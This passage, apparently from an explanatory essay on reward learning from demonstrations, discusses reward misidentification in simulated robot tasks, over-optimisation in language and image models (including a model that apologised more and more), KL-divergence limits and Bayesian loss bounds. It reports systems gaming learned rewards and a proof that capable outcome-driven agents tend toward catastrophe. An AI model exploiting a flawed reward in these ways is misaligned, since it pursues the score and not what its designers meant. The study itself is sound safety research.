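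The procedure keeps the ceiling and may lower it, so Christiano proposes improving the demonstrator. A person with AI assistants could give demonstrations that no unaided person could, and a learner could then copy them. He suspects this approach could make full use of whatever abilities AI systems have, but calls it a big open question.

### Past the demonstrations, nothing checks the reward

A learner that maximises its learned reward has no such protection. Suppose it has correctly learned from the driver that a higher road-quality score is better. A new map includes an airport runway, which scores 3 because it is wide, smooth and empty. The learned reward fits every trip the driver made, yet the learner takes the runway every time. Random errors in a reward do little harm if the learner stays among familiar options, but a learner that searches for the highest score will tend to find the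 options that the reward overrates most.

Tien, He and colleagues tested this in simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Their co-author Daniel Brown also led the work on T-REX and D-REX. The team added different amounts of noise to an expert agent's behaviour, as D-REX does to a clone's, and used the true reward to label which of two attempts was better. They fitted a reward to 52,326 of these comparisons, using the same kind of loss as T-REX, and then trained a learner to maximise the fitted reward.

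| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training data included the expert's noise-free attempts, so a learner that copied the best of the data well should have come close to the right-hand column. In these tasks, departing from the demonstrations did much more harm than stopping at the ceiling would have.

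In the feeding task, the failed policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124 under it, so weak optimisation didn't cause the failure. In most of the training data, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore tracked how far forward the spoon was instead of its distance from the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed happened to coincide with high reward in the data, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

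Checking the reward on more data of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem. Tien and colleagues found that a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy could produce a worse policy than one with 98.5%. In the feeding task, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training data than rewards learned from perfect labels, but further from it on the learners' final behaviour.

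The failures weren't inevitable. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot, and adding an input that recorded a successful scratch did the same for the scratching robot. HalfCheetah, one of the robots on which T-REX had succeeded, was a partial exception. With enough comparisons, its learned reward roughly agreed with the true one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. T-REX's success on HalfCheetah is therefore weak evidence about tasks with many interacting requirements.

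### Over-optimisation in larger models

Researchers who train language models and image generators call this problem over-optimisation. The learned reward keeps rising while true performance levels off or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is very consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

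Recent tests of image generators show that the damage varies with the reward. When *MEND* (2026), a training method, optimised a learned measure of beauty, that score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other measure of quality collapsed. When it instead optimised a model of which pictures people prefer, the other measures mostly levelled off. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, also warns that a reward with low prediction error can still lead to high regret after optimisation.

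An imperfect reward doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong, but it ranks everything correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring option does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider agents powerful enough to reshape their surroundings. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about the true reward. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because a robot that moves at random just falls over. They contrast outcome-based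 rewards with objectives that judge actions directly, as imitation does.

Their argument concerns settings where competently pursuing an arbitrary goal is much worse than acting at random. On the three roads, the two are equally bad because both earn 0 on average. They are also roughly equally bad in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is a low score. Success in such games is therefore little evidence of whether it is safe to exceed the demonstrator where a capable agent could do great damage.

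### Limiting the distance from the demonstrator

Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still produce something valuable. A common way to restrain a language model is to limit how far training can move it from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before. If that model learned by copying people, this limits the learner's distance from its demonstrators. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

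$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. A limit of zero forces an exact copy. For the 4:2:1 driver, always taking the good road has a divergence of ln(7/4), or about 0.56. With this limit and the correct reward, the learner earns 1. With the reversed reward it earns about −0.40, compared with −1 if there were no limit. It can never take the runway, since the driver never did and the divergence would be infinite. The limit therefore permits improvement and reduces the damage from a wrong reward, but it doesn't keep the learner at or above the driver's 3/7.

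Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how large the limit should be. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the limit on divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that suit a given question, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

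$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

At $p = 1$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this maximum and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller models on its choices in up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The formula limits the possible gain but doesn't rule out a loss.

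The divergence can also be hard to measure. Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for straying from the training data, using a trained classifier to estimate the distance. The learner exploited errors in the classifier as well, and performed even worse.

### Bounds on the possible loss

Brown's dissertation takes the more direct approach of calculating how badly a policy might do before anyone uses it. Bayesian IRL gives a probability to each candidate reward. The method calculates the policy's loss under each candidate and uses these probabilities to find a level that the loss has only, say, a 5% chance of exceeding. Brown measures the loss against the best policy for each reward. Measuring it against the demonstrator instead would show whether the learner is likely to fall below the demonstrator's level.

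In the earlier example, the observer considered only the correct road rewards and their reverse. After seven trips, the odds were 64 to 1 in favour of the correct ones, so the reversed rewards had a probability of 1/65, or about 1.5%. Always taking the good road beats the driver by 4/7 under the correct rewards and falls short by 4/7 under the reversed ones. At 95% confidence, the observer can therefore say that this policy will beat the driver by at least 4/7. At 99% confidence, it can't rule out the reversed rewards, so it can say only that the policy won't do worse than the driver by more than 4/7.

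This method permits improvement and gives a floor, but the floor is only as reliable as the error model. Suppose the driver with the switched signs makes 28 trips, in the proportions 2:4:1. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality compares the correct rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with rewards of 0, 1 and −1, and finds odds of 256 to 1 in favour of the wrong set. At 99% confidence, the observer predicts that always taking the middling road will beat the driver by 4/7 per trip, but it actually earns 0, which is 1/7 less per trip than the driver earns.

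Brown's first version of the method needs few demonstrations but is too slow for complex tasks, because ordinary Bayesian IRL has to work out good behaviour for each candidate reward. Bayesian REX, a later version, skips that calculation by using rankings. Like T-REX, it scores each candidate reward by how well the reward predicts which demonstration ranks higher. The time saved makes the bounds practical for Atari games. The method assumes that the rankings are informative and that the features capture what matters. If no feature distinguishes a runway from a road, every candidate reward may be wrong in the same way, and the bound won't reveal the error.

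Brown also uses the probabilities to train a policy that balances expected return against risk. In the example with odds of 64 to 1, a learner that considers only the worst case relative to the driver can at best match the driver's 3/7. If it gives the expected gain slightly more than half the weight, it takes the good road every time. The designer must therefore decide how much of the floor to give up for a likely improvement. In another of Brown's methods, the learner asks the demonstrator for help where the risk is greatest, which can reduce the uncertainty.

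D-REX has no explicit floor, but Brown and colleagues did report the lowest score that each method recorded in their Atari tests:

| Game | D-REX's worst | Demonstrator's worst | GAIL's worst | Cloning's worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,916 | 900 | 352 | 528 |
| Breakout | 62 | 17 | 0 | 13 |
| Enduro | 152 | 37 | 13 | 35 |
| Pong | −21 | −5 | −14 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 7,675 | 575 | 350 | 650 |
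| Seaquest | 800 | 320 | 260 | 280 |
| Space Invaders | 575 | 190 | 235 | 120 |

D-REX's worst game was better than the demonstrator's in six of the seven titles, so its higher averages there didn't come with occasional very bad games. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost every point in its worst game, while the clone never scored below −2. A designer who couldn't see the true score would have had no warning of that failure.

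These figures are the lowest scores in a sample, so they don't guarantee a minimum. Like the averages, they come from 20 games played by the policy from the best of three training runs. A policy that failed badly in one game out of seven, on average, would still have about a 5% chance of playing 20 games without a bad failure.
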